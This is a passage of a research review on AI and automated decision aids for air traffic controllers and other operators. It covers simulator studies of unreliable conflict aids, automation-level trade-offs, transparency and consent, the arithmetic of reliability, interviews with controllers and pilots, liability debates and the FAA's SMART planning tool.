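| What an automatic device is doing and why something failed | Licensed nuclear operators | Live plant disturbances | Faster responses and better detection |
| An agent's past and planned actions, on separate displays | Licensed nuclear operators | A plant start-up | No benefit, and fewer deviations detected |
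| The reasoning of a collision-avoidance system | Professional navigators | As long as they needed, with researchers timing them | Better understanding, but slower |
| The calculation behind a recommendation | Students | Up to 25 seconds | More good advice accepted, and faster decisions |
| A confidence label | Students | Up to 25 seconds | No overall benefit |
| The conflict and the solution, on the radar screen | Spanish controllers | Minutes | Controllers called it very useful |
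| The algorithm's steps | Spanish flow managers | Planning for the next day | Wanted only for training and certification |

The students decided faster with more information, while the navigators took longer. The tasks probably explain the difference, because extra information saves time when it replaces work the operator would have to do. The graph in the transparent display showed the students the Recommender's result for the effect of rain on travel time, which they otherwise had to work out in their heads. The navigators had to understand the system, so its reasoning gave them more to take in.

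Showing the predicted separation helps a controller who has a few minutes to solve a conflict, because it is hard to work out by eye. Naming a restriction or a third aircraft that affected the advice can also help. An account of how the network weighed its inputs does not help the controller, though an instructor or a safety assessor may need it.

None of these experiments shows that a transparent display led professional controllers to reject more bad advice. The closest evidence is from the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, in which several groups of mostly non-expert participants judged proposals more accurately. The later student experiments suggest that much of such a gain can come from accepting good advice more often.

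Research from 2025 and 2026 has not clearly filled this gap, and power grids and railways still appear to lack comparable experiments. In process control, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether data on operators' behaviour can predict whether they will respond correctly to alarms. A display could use such predictions to give more help to an operator who seems likely to make a mistake, but researchers would have to test whether the operator notices the help in time.

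## Simulator experiments on wrong advice and its timing

Controllers can be worse at spotting a conflict with an unreliable aid than with no aid. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with software meant to help them detect conflicts. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower workload than without it. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one conflict better without it. This problem could not have appeared in MUFASA, because every advisory in it was safe.

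An adviser can fail silently, by overlooking the conflict between aircraft A and B, or openly, by proposing a 10-degree turn that leaves them only 4.9 miles apart. The experiments with controllers predate current AI and mostly concern conflict warnings, so they are a better guide to silent failures than to bad turns.

### People working with an unreliable conflict aid

In a 1989 FAA test, participants with an aid found the conflicts it missed about as well overall as participants without it. The researchers had expected people with an aid to depend on it and search the radar less, which would make them slower to find missed conflicts and more likely to overlook them than people who had never had an aid.

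In 2009, Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation (General Aviation News, 2009). After the system failed, those who had used more automation were worse at detecting collisions.

Rovira and Parasuraman tested certified controllers with two imperfect conflict-warning aids in 2010. In *Separation Management* (2012), an FAA analysis of how reliable conflict warnings need to be, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues calculated how much each aid changed the controllers' performance. One aid caught two-thirds of the conflicts with no false alarms and made almost no difference (0.07 standard deviations). The other caught every conflict, though a quarter of its warnings were false, and improved performance by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate gain.

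An aid can leave controllers' average detection rate unchanged while making them much worse at finding the conflicts it misses, for which they are the only safeguard. Suppose that controllers find 90% of conflicts unaided. With an aid that flags two-thirds of conflicts, they find 98% of the flagged ones but only 74% of the others, so their overall rate is still 90%. A developer therefore needs separate detection rates for the cases the aid gets right and those it gets wrong.

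### Misses, false alarms and reliability

People are more likely to overlook an automated system's misses than its false alarms, because a miss produces no alert that would prompt them to check. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. They also detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

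Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays, including the least reliable one. Their chance of detecting a failure also stayed mostly the same whatever the reliability. This conflicts with a common view among researchers that operators are less likely to recognise a failure the more reliable the automation is. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, an Idaho National Laboratory report by Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), drew that conclusion from earlier literature.

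The disagreement matters to a developer deciding whether to improve a model. If people always notice half of the failures, raising reliability from 70% to 95% cuts the unnoticed failures in 1,000 cases from 150 to 25. If people become less watchful as reliability rises, the gain is smaller. The 2019 participants used all the displays in a single study, which may not reflect what happens when a controller works with one very reliable system for years.

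Rein and colleagues combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They put the break-even point at 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). That estimate is not a usable standard for a controller's adviser. Only two of the studies found any harm from automation, both from the same research group and with similar tasks, and only one study concerned air traffic control. Rein and colleagues also note that controllers already perform well without help, so an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might still worsen their performance.

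### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers believe that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after Wickens's comparison with a falling tree. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the evidence from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when software takes over more stages of a task or does more within one stage.

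The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A score of 1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Average score | What happened as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | Worse |
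| Workload | −0.24 | Lower, though just short of statistical significance |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Worse |

The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. This finding applies directly to advisers, because an adviser would propose a turn to resolve the conflict between aircraft A and B as well as predict it.

However, "failure" in the meta-analysis meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. Controllers would know at once that an adviser had stopped working, but they could miss a plausible but wrong turn suggested by a working adviser that was right the last 50 times. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence on lost skill and awareness than on whether controllers catch a bad advisory.

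### The dispute over realistic simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off exists in complex workplaces. They gave their reasons in a 2018 exchange with David Kaber, who had reviewed the evidence on levels of automation. Kaber accepted that individual experiments had inconsistent results, but he wanted to refine the levels instead of abandoning them. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finer categories would not fix a model that predicts poorly. Wickens (2017) was more optimistic, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that changes to the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

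Part of the dispute is whether a single scale of automation levels helps designers. Jamieson and Skraaning cite airlines that began with a fixed ladder of levels for their pilots but later dropped it, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently. An air traffic adviser could have the same problem if controllers can separately turn off conflict warnings, proposed turns and automatic sending.

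Jamieson and Skraaning's more serious objection is that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included people other than students, and those four show little sign of a trade-off. But only one of the four, Metzger and Parasuraman's, has a score for performance after the automation failed. It scored zero on all six outcomes that the meta-analysis recorded, even though Metzger and Parasuraman reported better detection of one conflict without the inaccurate aid. The scoring depended on statistical significance, so a small experiment can have a real effect and still score zero. Experiments with professionals are usually small, so zeros are weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't affect professionals.

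Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation dealt with the fault no worse than the others. They also scored higher on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

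Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, for several reasons:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedure kept working.
- The awareness test asked which plant readings were important, not what their values were.
- There was no measure of routine performance.
- With eight crews in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a decline.
- The operators' own ratings of how far they had lost track did follow the predicted pattern.

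The first point matters most for advisers. A stuck valve is like a pilot turning aircraft A the wrong way while the adviser is working correctly. Good software should help the controller in that situation, but it doesn't test what happens when the adviser itself is wrong. The last point is weaker because people are poor judges of their own awareness.

Neither the student experiments nor the research on nuclear crews provides the evidence that a designer of an adviser needs. The student experiments included real automation failures and controlled the conditions well, but students with a few hours of practice have no professional habits to fall back on. The nuclear crews had those habits, along with colleagues and written procedures to catch mistakes, but their automation did not fail. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the application to real workplaces an open issue.

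Not all later writers have been as cautious. Johnson (2025), for example, describes the trade-offs as clear. Tao (2021) found part of the pattern with emergency procedures for nuclear plants, where a high level of automation gave good performance and lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness. For a controller's adviser, it is sensible to treat the trade-off as a risk and test for it with professional controllers and deliberately wrong advisories.

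### One option or several

In the Idaho National Laboratory experiments of 2014 and 2015, one condition worked like an adviser. Participants ran a simplified process plant with two product streams. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students with little training. The automation failed when a pump did not start after a valve had opened, and the students had to notice this and run the pump by hand. The second experiment used a range of faults and changes in operating conditions.

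| Who did the work | Normal operation, second experiment | After a fault, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The participant did everything | Weakest | Good |
| The software offered possible actions, the participant chose one and the software carried it out | Better, but below the next two | About as good as by hand |
| The participant could hand over any of four tasks to the software | Close to full automation | No better than choosing from options |
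| The software did everything | Best | Worst |

Letting people choose what to delegate improved normal operation but not recovery from faults, although Oxstrand and colleagues had hoped it would combine the benefits of automation with good recovery. People who chose from a set of options recovered well, possibly because they had to keep following the process to choose. The first experiment found no clear difference between delegating and choosing from options.

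These results favour an adviser that leaves the choice to the operator over one that takes over completely. They do not show whether the adviser should offer one option or several, because no condition offered a single recommendation. The Spanish controllers in TAPAS asked for one solution by default, but that preference does not show how well they would catch a bad one.

Showing a controller several options could help or harm. A controller who sees turns of 15 and 20 degrees right for aircraft A has to compare them, and may notice that one passes close to a third aircraft. But if the software has overlooked that aircraft, every option may share that mistake. A list also takes longer to read and can seem to include everything worth considering. An experimenter could test this by planting the same error in a single recommendation and in a list of three.

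### Consent before execution

Requiring approval is the usual way to keep the operator in charge. Nuclear researchers call this management by consent and compare it with management by exception, in which the software acts on its own unless certain circumstances arise or the operator intervenes.

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports simulator research for the US nuclear regulator that used emergency procedures. Giving the software more autonomy did not consistently reduce people's workload, and sometimes raised it. It made them faster in some tasks but not in others. Their trust in the automation stayed about the same.

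*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, published in 2025, reports results for novice students who worked alone. They rated the time pressure at 28 out of 100 under management by exception and 19 when the software waited for their consent. They also reacted about a fifth faster on a second task under management by exception, but were not significantly more accurate. They may have felt more time pressure in that mode because the software set the pace.

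This is a mild argument for requiring a controller's consent, since an adviser that waits for approval adds less time pressure. But consent protects against bad advice only if the operator checks the advice before approving it, and the student experiment measured workload, trust and speed, not whether people refused a wrong step. MUFASA's comparison of approval with automatic action doesn't settle this either, because controllers seldom let the time run out.

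A developer can measure how much protection a controller's consent provides by planting a few unsafe advisories in a simulation and counting how many the controller approves. Response times would also be useful, because a controller who approves unsafe turns as quickly as safe ones is probably not checking them.

### Advice before or after the operator has a plan

MAHALO's guideline 2.11, that advice should arrive before the operator has decided what to do, is based on the team's judgement and what controllers told them. The trials in Italy and Sweden can't support it, because timing was only one of several differences between them.

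When safety matters more than speed, there is a good argument for having the controller plan before seeing the advice. Suppose a controller's plan is wrong in 2% of conflicts and the adviser is wrong in 1%. If the advice comes first and the controller accepts it without checking, 1 conflict in 100 gets a bad solution. If the controller plans first and the two make mistakes independently, both are wrong in only 1 conflict in 5,000. When only one is wrong, the two plans almost always differ, which gives the controller a reason to look again.

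The real benefit would be smaller. Difficult traffic is likely to cause errors by both the controller and the software, so their errors would coincide more often than this. The controller may also make the wrong choice when the two disagree, and planning first uses up most of the time the adviser was supposed to save. Personalised advice weakens the safeguard further, because it can repeat the controller's mistakes.

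Whether the adviser shows its solution before or after the controller enters a plan could depend on the time available. With five minutes before aircraft A and B meet, the adviser could wait half a minute for the controller's plan. With two minutes left, it should show its solution immediately. This is a proposal for an experiment, and the right waiting time is unknown.

### Checking the operator's own plan

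Software can check the operator's solution instead of proposing its own. In what-if probing, the operator requests the check, as American controllers can already do by entering a trial plan. In critique, the software checks every plan and alerts the operator only if it finds a problem, which is close to what EASA's teamwork objectives describe.

Controllers can probe only when they have the time and a reason to ask. Rein and colleagues noted in 2012 that the American trial-planning tool was available only on the radar associate's display. A controller working a sector alone, particularly in heavy traffic, would rarely look at it, even though a second opinion would have been most valuable then.

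Critique avoids this weakness because it covers plans the controller believes are fine. It also leaves the controller to solve the problem, which should preserve skill and awareness better than a finished solution does. Its weakness is that controllers will learn to dismiss the software if it objects to many good plans.

EASA's objectives for this kind of teamwork are a regulator's expectations, not experimental findings. In their teamwork requirements, the Idaho researchers advised designers to minimise interruptions, control the level of detail and let the operator direct the software's reasoning. They derived this advice largely from models of how human teams work, and listed testing it as future research.

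Process plants would need their own experiments. Software that ranks alarms can put an important one at the bottom of the list, which is a silent failure like an overlooked conflict. The 2025 research on predicting operators' responses to alarms does not establish whether operators would notice if an AI had ranked an alarm wrongly.

### What 99% reliable means

A reliability figure means little unless you know how often the event occurs. Rein and colleagues show this with the American conflict probe, which FAA engineers had tested on recorded Washington traffic. The engineers changed the flights' timing to create conflicts, then examined every pair of aircraft that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. With the best settings, the probe was correct about 96% of the time, yet only about 20% of its warnings were true.

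Both figures can be correct because conflicts were rare. The reported rates fit roughly these numbers for every 10,000 pairs:

| | Warning in time | No warning, or a late one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 86 | 8 | 94 |
| No conflict | 347 | 9,559 | 9,906 |

The probe made the right choice for 9,645 pairs of aircraft, correctly warning about 86 and correctly giving no warning about 9,559. But 347 of its 433 warnings were false, and most of its correct choices were to give no warning about aircraft that no controller would have worried about. If those choices are excluded, its reliability falls from 96% to about 19%. Rein and colleagues add that controllers may still welcome some of the false warnings, because a situation that is not yet close to a conflict could develop into one for operational reasons.

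The useful figure for an adviser is the share of its advisories that are sound. If 99% are sound and a controller receives 20 per shift, a wrong one appears once every five shifts on average, and 82% of shifts have none. If one wrong advisory in ten would cause a loss of separation, the controller receives a dangerous one about once in 50 shifts, or four times in a working year of 200 shifts. A centre with 200 such controllers would have 800 a year. Even if the controllers caught 95%, they would miss 40.

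Wrong advisories are hard to catch because they are rare. If 1% are wrong and each check takes ten seconds, a controller spends nearly 17 minutes on checks for each wrong advisory. The controller's doubts will also usually be mistaken. If a quick check raises doubts about 90% of wrong advisories and 5% of sound ones, then out of 1,000 advisories the controller will doubt 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 sound ones, so about 85% of the doubted advisories will be sound. A controller who keeps finding that the adviser was right has good reason to stop checking, and will then miss the wrong advisories.

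### Why rare errors are hard to study

By the same arithmetic, experiments that rely on natural errors need many simulator sessions. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new display raises the detection of wrong advisories from 60% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that large, they need about 80 wrong advisories with each display, or 160 in total. At a natural error rate of 1%, that takes 16,000 advisories, or 800 sessions with 20 advisories each.

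Researchers therefore plant errors, which changes the situation they want to study. One wrong advisory in a session of 20 advisories makes the adviser only 95% reliable. Once controllers have caught it, they will probably examine the rest more carefully, so each controller provides only one response to an unexpected error. Comparing the two displays would then require about 160 controllers, and MAHALO had 34. With 34 controllers split between the displays, the margin of error on a 20-point difference would be about 30 points either way.

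Several centres could pool their results by using the same simulated conflict and the same planted error. They could also include one wrong advisory, unannounced, in each controller's regular simulator training, after a long run of correct ones. This would resemble working conditions more than a one-day trial does, and the sample would grow with every round of training. The centres would have to report results for each controller's first wrong advisory separately from results for later ones, because only the first show how well a controller who has come to trust the adviser catches its mistake.

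## What controllers and other operators say

Controllers already work with tools that are sometimes wrong, and they can describe how they cope. Researchers have interviewed them, watched them at work and recorded their comments on experimental AI agents. This evidence shows what operators need from an adviser, how they talk about it and why they might refuse it. It can't show how often they would catch a wrong advisory, and people don't always act on their stated preferences.

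### Watching Hawk and Falcon

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched Project Bluebird's two agents run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it can't show how widely controllers shared any opinion.

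The display marked "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that limits what a selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. The team chose this after talking to controllers, who sort traffic the same way. When an aircraft was selected, coloured circles marked the others the agent had taken into account. The screen also listed the agent's clearances and, for Falcon, drew the planned paths.

The circles helped controllers find faults. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, two aircraft 10 miles apart at the same level would take 25 minutes to come within 5 miles of each other. In that time they would fly about 200 miles and probably leave the sector. The controllers could trace Hawk's caution to how it treats small differences in speed.

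The controllers could not explain everything Hawk did. It kept giving headings to one aircraft that they thought could have gone back to its own navigation, and nothing on the screen showed why. Marking the relevant traffic shows which aircraft an agent has taken into account, but it helps little when the agent fails to issue a clearance that it should have issued.

Controllers found Hawk easier to read than Falcon. Hawk marks aircraft that risk losing separation from the selected one, and it chooses only the next clearance. Falcon also includes aircraft that affect those aircraft, and plans for the whole group together. If aircraft A must avoid aircraft B, and moving B would bring it close to aircraft C, Falcon gives the controller three plans to follow. One comment was that Falcon's display was "a lot to interpret", although controllers also saw the benefit of complete plans. Hawk is clearer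 partly because it plans less, so tidying Falcon's screen alone wouldn't make it as clear.

Understanding an agent did not make controllers trust it. They often judged the agents' work below the standard of good controlling, and they became more negative when a fault recurred. An agent can keep every aircraft apart and still leave one on a heading for too long, which lengthens its flight. The instructors who assessed the agents for Carvell and colleagues graded technique as well as separation. The controllers were only observing and were not responsible for the traffic, so they might notice less if they also had to talk to pilots.

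### How controllers judge their present tools

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how controllers use the tools they already have. They observed work in two British operations rooms and in training simulators, and held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors. Trust in technology had not been a significant issue in earlier field studies of British and American controllers, perhaps because their main tools then were radar and paper strips.

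Controllers now use software that predicts conflicts, and they trust it more in some situations than in others. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but that a few situations called for caution. Controllers learn where a tool is reliable from experience and from colleagues on their watch, the group that works the same shifts. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge the tool's "trust contours".

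A follow-up paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), lists how controllers check a tool. Controllers watch for situations in which it is known to fail, draw on their understanding of how it works, query it and compare it with other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect AI tool can be useful, provided controllers can recognise where it is unreliable. Their conclusion is persuasive for mistakes that recur in recognisable situations. Suppose an adviser makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 advisories. A controller who receives 20 advisories per shift would see it about once in 50 shifts, but a watch of 25 controllers would see it about once every two shifts. By talking to each other, they could learn about a mistake that most of them had never seen.

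Controllers can learn an adviser's weak points only from mistakes that somebody notices. They can describe the false warnings they have learned to ignore, but not a missed conflict that nobody spotted. Retraining the model could also change its weak points, so that what the watch knows about them is out of date. Developers would have to tell controllers what had changed, and perhaps let them try the new version in a simulator first.

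Controllers adjust their trust in colleagues too. They use more shortcuts and unspoken agreements with familiar, experienced colleagues, and work more formally with newly qualified ones, stating their intentions explicitly. They can rely on a new colleague's basic competence because they trust the training and the qualification. A formal assessment like the one Hawk and Falcon took could give them a similar reason to rely on an adviser's basic competence, but a watch would still need experience with the adviser to learn when shortcuts were safe.

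Procter and Rouncefield also warn that controllers may lose skills if they only supervise an agent. British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector. Regulators would have to decide whether time spent approving advisories counts towards those 14 hours.

### What airline pilots asked for

The most detailed interviews about AI advice are with pilots. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied how pilots choose another airport when they can't reach their destination. Thirty-two pilots from four German airlines each handled three emergencies in a simulator while thinking aloud, and then gave an interview. The software scored airports with a hand-tuned formula instead of machine learning, but it weighed so many criteria that pilots would have found it hard to work out why it recommended an airport.

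Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was a quick overview of information they normally collect from several places. Seventeen asked what the system had taken into account, for example whether the time to an airport included the approach. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport, and four wondered how it weighted the criteria. Zhang and colleagues sum up the pilots' main question as "How does the information fit my intention?"

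A controller could likewise ask whether a predicted separation of 7.4 miles for aircraft A assumes an immediate turn and whether it includes the wind. The screen could show both in a short label, without describing the algorithm. In a review of 48 articles, Theis and colleagues similarly found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behaviour.

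Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some felt a finished answer left them out of the decision, and two warned that checking it could slow them down. Others said questioning the system was part of their job.

Several pilots wanted help with their own reasoning before they saw an answer. They suggested entering their criteria first, or seeing the recommendation only after making a choice. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer can give an independent opinion. Their suggestions provide the same safeguard as the proposal that controllers make a plan before they see an advisory.

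### Where controllers draw the line

Surveys have also looked for the point at which controllers reject automation. In *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier found that this "tipping point" comes when the software takes the decision away from the controller. An adviser that controllers can overrule stays short of that point. In the same research, which had begun by 2011, trust and job satisfaction explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in controllers' willingness to accept automation.

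Bekier then surveyed 20 controllers and identified user-friendliness, functionality and quality as important. These factors predicted very little in a later test with people who were not controllers, but the tipping point was in the same place. The reluctance to give up decisions may therefore be common among people in general. Langford, Kille and colleagues (2022) found the same preference in an online survey of current and former Australian controllers, who were more likely to accept tools that assisted them than tools that took over their decisions and authority.

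*Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure* describes an experiment in which 40 people trained on an air traffic program and then worked with and without automated help. After working with the automation, they accepted less of it than before. This casts some doubt on Westin's idea that an adviser could move away from a controller's habits as trust grows, although one short exercise is weak evidence about months of use.

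Controllers also care which tasks the software takes over. *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse* (Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, 2011) found that they value automation that removes boring, standardised tasks and keeps them mentally challenged. Through interviews, workshops and an online survey, Michèle Rieth identified three needs: to feel competent, to control work decisions and to be connected to other people (reported in Aviation Today's *How increasing levels of automation impact air traffic controllers*, 2022).

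A conflict adviser could easily solve the interesting problem and leave these controllers to check the answer, which is the opposite of what they want. Automating routine handovers first would fit their preferences better. It would also give a centre experience with software whose mistakes are easier to correct.

### What aviation professionals told EASA

EASA's survey on AI ethics is more recent but less specific to controllers. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports how 231 aviation professionals responded to eight hypothetical situations. About three-quarters of them worked directly with AI systems, but the published profile of respondents does not give the number of controllers. EASA released the results in September 2025, about 20 months after the survey closed (EASA, 2025).

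Respondents gave the lowest ratings to a situation set in 2035. In it, an AI system has kept aircraft apart for years, and controllers practise taking over only in a simulator, every three months. A cyberattack then disables the system in heavy traffic. The average rating was 3.62 out of 7, and 53% of respondents were uncomfortable with their ability to cope, while 32% were comfortable. The most common request from those who objected was for regular manual practice.

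The questions for this situation were about whether respondents felt ready to take over, not whether they approved of the AI. The low score is therefore evidence that they fear losing skills, but it does not measure how much skill controllers would lose.

Another situation paired a human planner with a "Digital Executive" that detects and resolves conflicts by itself. Of those who answered, 58% accepted it and 20% did not. This system goes beyond the tipping point in Bekier's surveys, because the software makes the decisions. The different mix of respondents may explain the result, so it doesn't show that controllers would accept such a system.

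Berlenga also asked who should be responsible if the Digital Executive caused a loss of separation. Thirty-four per cent named the air traffic service provider, 23% the system's designer and 13% the human planner. Only 6% named the planner when asked who should be accountable. One respondent feared that the automation's mistakes "would be made mine".

### Responsibility without authority

Liability is also a central concern for the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). Its policy, set out in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), is that AI should only support decisions and that controllers should bear less responsibility as automation grows and they become less able to intervene. The paper adds that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability for it has been settled.

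Controllers can be blamed whether they accept or reject an adviser's suggestion. If they accept a bad advisory, an investigator may ask why they did not check it, and if they reject a good one and their own solution fails, the recording will show that they had a better option. IFATCA asks what liability a controller would face for declining to use a tool, and points out that the existing legal framework does not address the particular problems of people working with automated systems.

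IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (April 2026) argues that controllers can't reasonably be held fully accountable for errors from opaque automation whose design and testing they can't influence. It calls for responsibility to follow actual control and knowledge. This is a better test than whether a reject button exists, because a controller with ten seconds to judge an unfamiliar turn has the authority to refuse it but may have no practical way of knowing that it is wrong.

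The federation has an interest in protecting controllers' jobs and legal position, and it lists possible job losses among its concerns. But EASA's broader group of respondents also placed little of the blame on the human planner, so the argument about liability does not depend on controllers' self-interest. Pilots' organisations take a similar position on authority. The European Cockpit Association and the international pilots' federation IFALPA defend human control in a joint paper described in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026).

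IFATCA also complains that developers involve controllers too late, often only when a tool reaches simulation or validation. Controllers want a say in whether the tool is needed. They want to understand its recommendations, not to be trained to program it.

### The case for more automation

Supporters of more automation point to growing traffic. Global air travel may more than double by 2050, according to Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), and hiring more controllers may not be enough. A single controller normally directs the aircraft in a sector, so adding controllers could require a major redesign of the airspace.

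Smaller sectors also leave less time for planning. An aircraft flying 8 miles a minute crosses a 100-mile sector in about 12 minutes. If the provider cuts the sector in half, each controller has the aircraft for only about 6 minutes, and the two must arrange an extra handover. An adviser that helped one controller handle more aircraft would avoid this.

This argument conflicts with IFATCA's policy that controllers must always be able to manage their traffic safely if the tools fail. Suppose a controller can handle 12 aircraft alone and 18 with an adviser. If the adviser fails when there are 18, the controller has six too many. The provider could keep the limit at 12, which gives up the extra capacity, or show that the controller can keep all 18 apart while other sectors send fewer aircraft. Fail-safe clearances would make the second option easier.

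Pilots and controllers see other benefits. Four of the pilots in the 2024 study said AI could reduce human error, for example by drawing attention to a good but less familiar airport. IFATCA sees potential in better predictions and in processing speech and images, but suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in separating aircraft. This suspicion is based on professional judgement rather than tests, and designs can improve quickly, as Hawk's did during 2025.

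### When actions differ from stated preferences

The study of pilots is especially useful because it recorded decisions as well as opinions. Eight pilots used each version of the software. In one emergency, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The software favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for other diverted flights filling it. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in its table.

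| Version of the software | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport information only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Highlighted problems at airports, before and during the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights beforehand, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold if corrected for three comparisons. The study therefore gives some evidence that recommendations narrowed pilots' thinking, but it does not show that early highlights prevent this.

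More pilots liked recommendations than disliked them, even though the group that relied on them alone made this mistake most often. All the pilots accepted the highlights, and some found them less patronising. Yet many found it hard to ignore a red mark for a slightly wet runway that they considered safe. A designer who relied only on the interviews might treat highlights as harmless.

Controllers' preferences can be an equally unreliable guide to what they will do. In MUFASA, controllers rejected some of the replays, and in the 2015 follow-up they were poor at predicting their own behaviour.

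Pressure can also change what people choose. Before their main study, Zhang and colleagues asked four other pilots where they would land if a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. These pilots said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, not divert to Casablanca. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots in the main study chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer. That included almost all of those who had no AI support.

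## Advisory tools in service and in accident reports

By late 2026, the FAA was using AI as a planning tool to suggest routes and departure times, while controllers still worked out for themselves the turns and climbs that keep aircraft apart. In Europe, a long-established program assigns take-off slots, but the most advanced system for solving conflicts was still a prototype in January 2026. Tools in service fail in ways that simulator trials seldom include. In two disasters, in 2002 and 2003, people relied on a warning function without knowing it was impaired.

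### The FAA's planning system

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) for flights at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. The software company Air Space Intelligence supplies it under a 12-year contract worth $875 million, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026).

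SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It predicts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends changes to routes and schedules. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes what happens to a recommendation:

1. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send a recommendation to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
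2. The command centre passes it to the facilities responsible for the airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on it.

Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that local controllers make the final decision instead. Whether a manager or a controller decides matters for responsibility, because a manager can weigh a new route against the day's staffing, while a controller would have to consider it between radio calls.

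The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), said the new software would work days, weeks or even months ahead, identifying delays and unused airspace. SMART also updates its forecasts during the day. The FAA planned to limit the first demonstration to en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo).

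### Planning traffic and keeping aircraft apart

The public debate has confused conflicts in traffic planning with conflicts between individual aircraft. In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA says the system identifies "potential conflicts before they occur", referring to schedules, weather and airport capacity. It calls SMART a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for separation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had blurred this distinction in April 2026 when he said, as Travel Tomorrow reported, that a controller would get a notice to change one aircraft's path slightly an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, instead of 15 minutes.

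Software can usefully predict two hours ahead that a sector will be crowded, but it can hardly predict whether two particular aircraft will pass 4 miles apart or 6. By a rough calculation, a 5-knot error in an aircraft's forecast ground speed puts its predicted position off by 1.25 miles after 15 minutes and by 10 miles after two hours, which is twice the separation minimum. An aircraft that leaves the gate five minutes late and flies at 8 miles a minute will be 40 miles behind its forecast position.

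| Tool | How far ahead it looks | What it produces | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Hours to months | Suggested routes and departure times | Local managers |
| Slot allocation in Europe | Hours | A take-off time for each delayed flight | Airlines and departure airports |
| American conflict probe | About 20 minutes | A warning of a predicted conflict | The sector team |
| Short-term conflict alert | Up to 2 minutes | A warning | The controller |
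| TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners | Under a minute | An instruction to climb or descend | The pilots |

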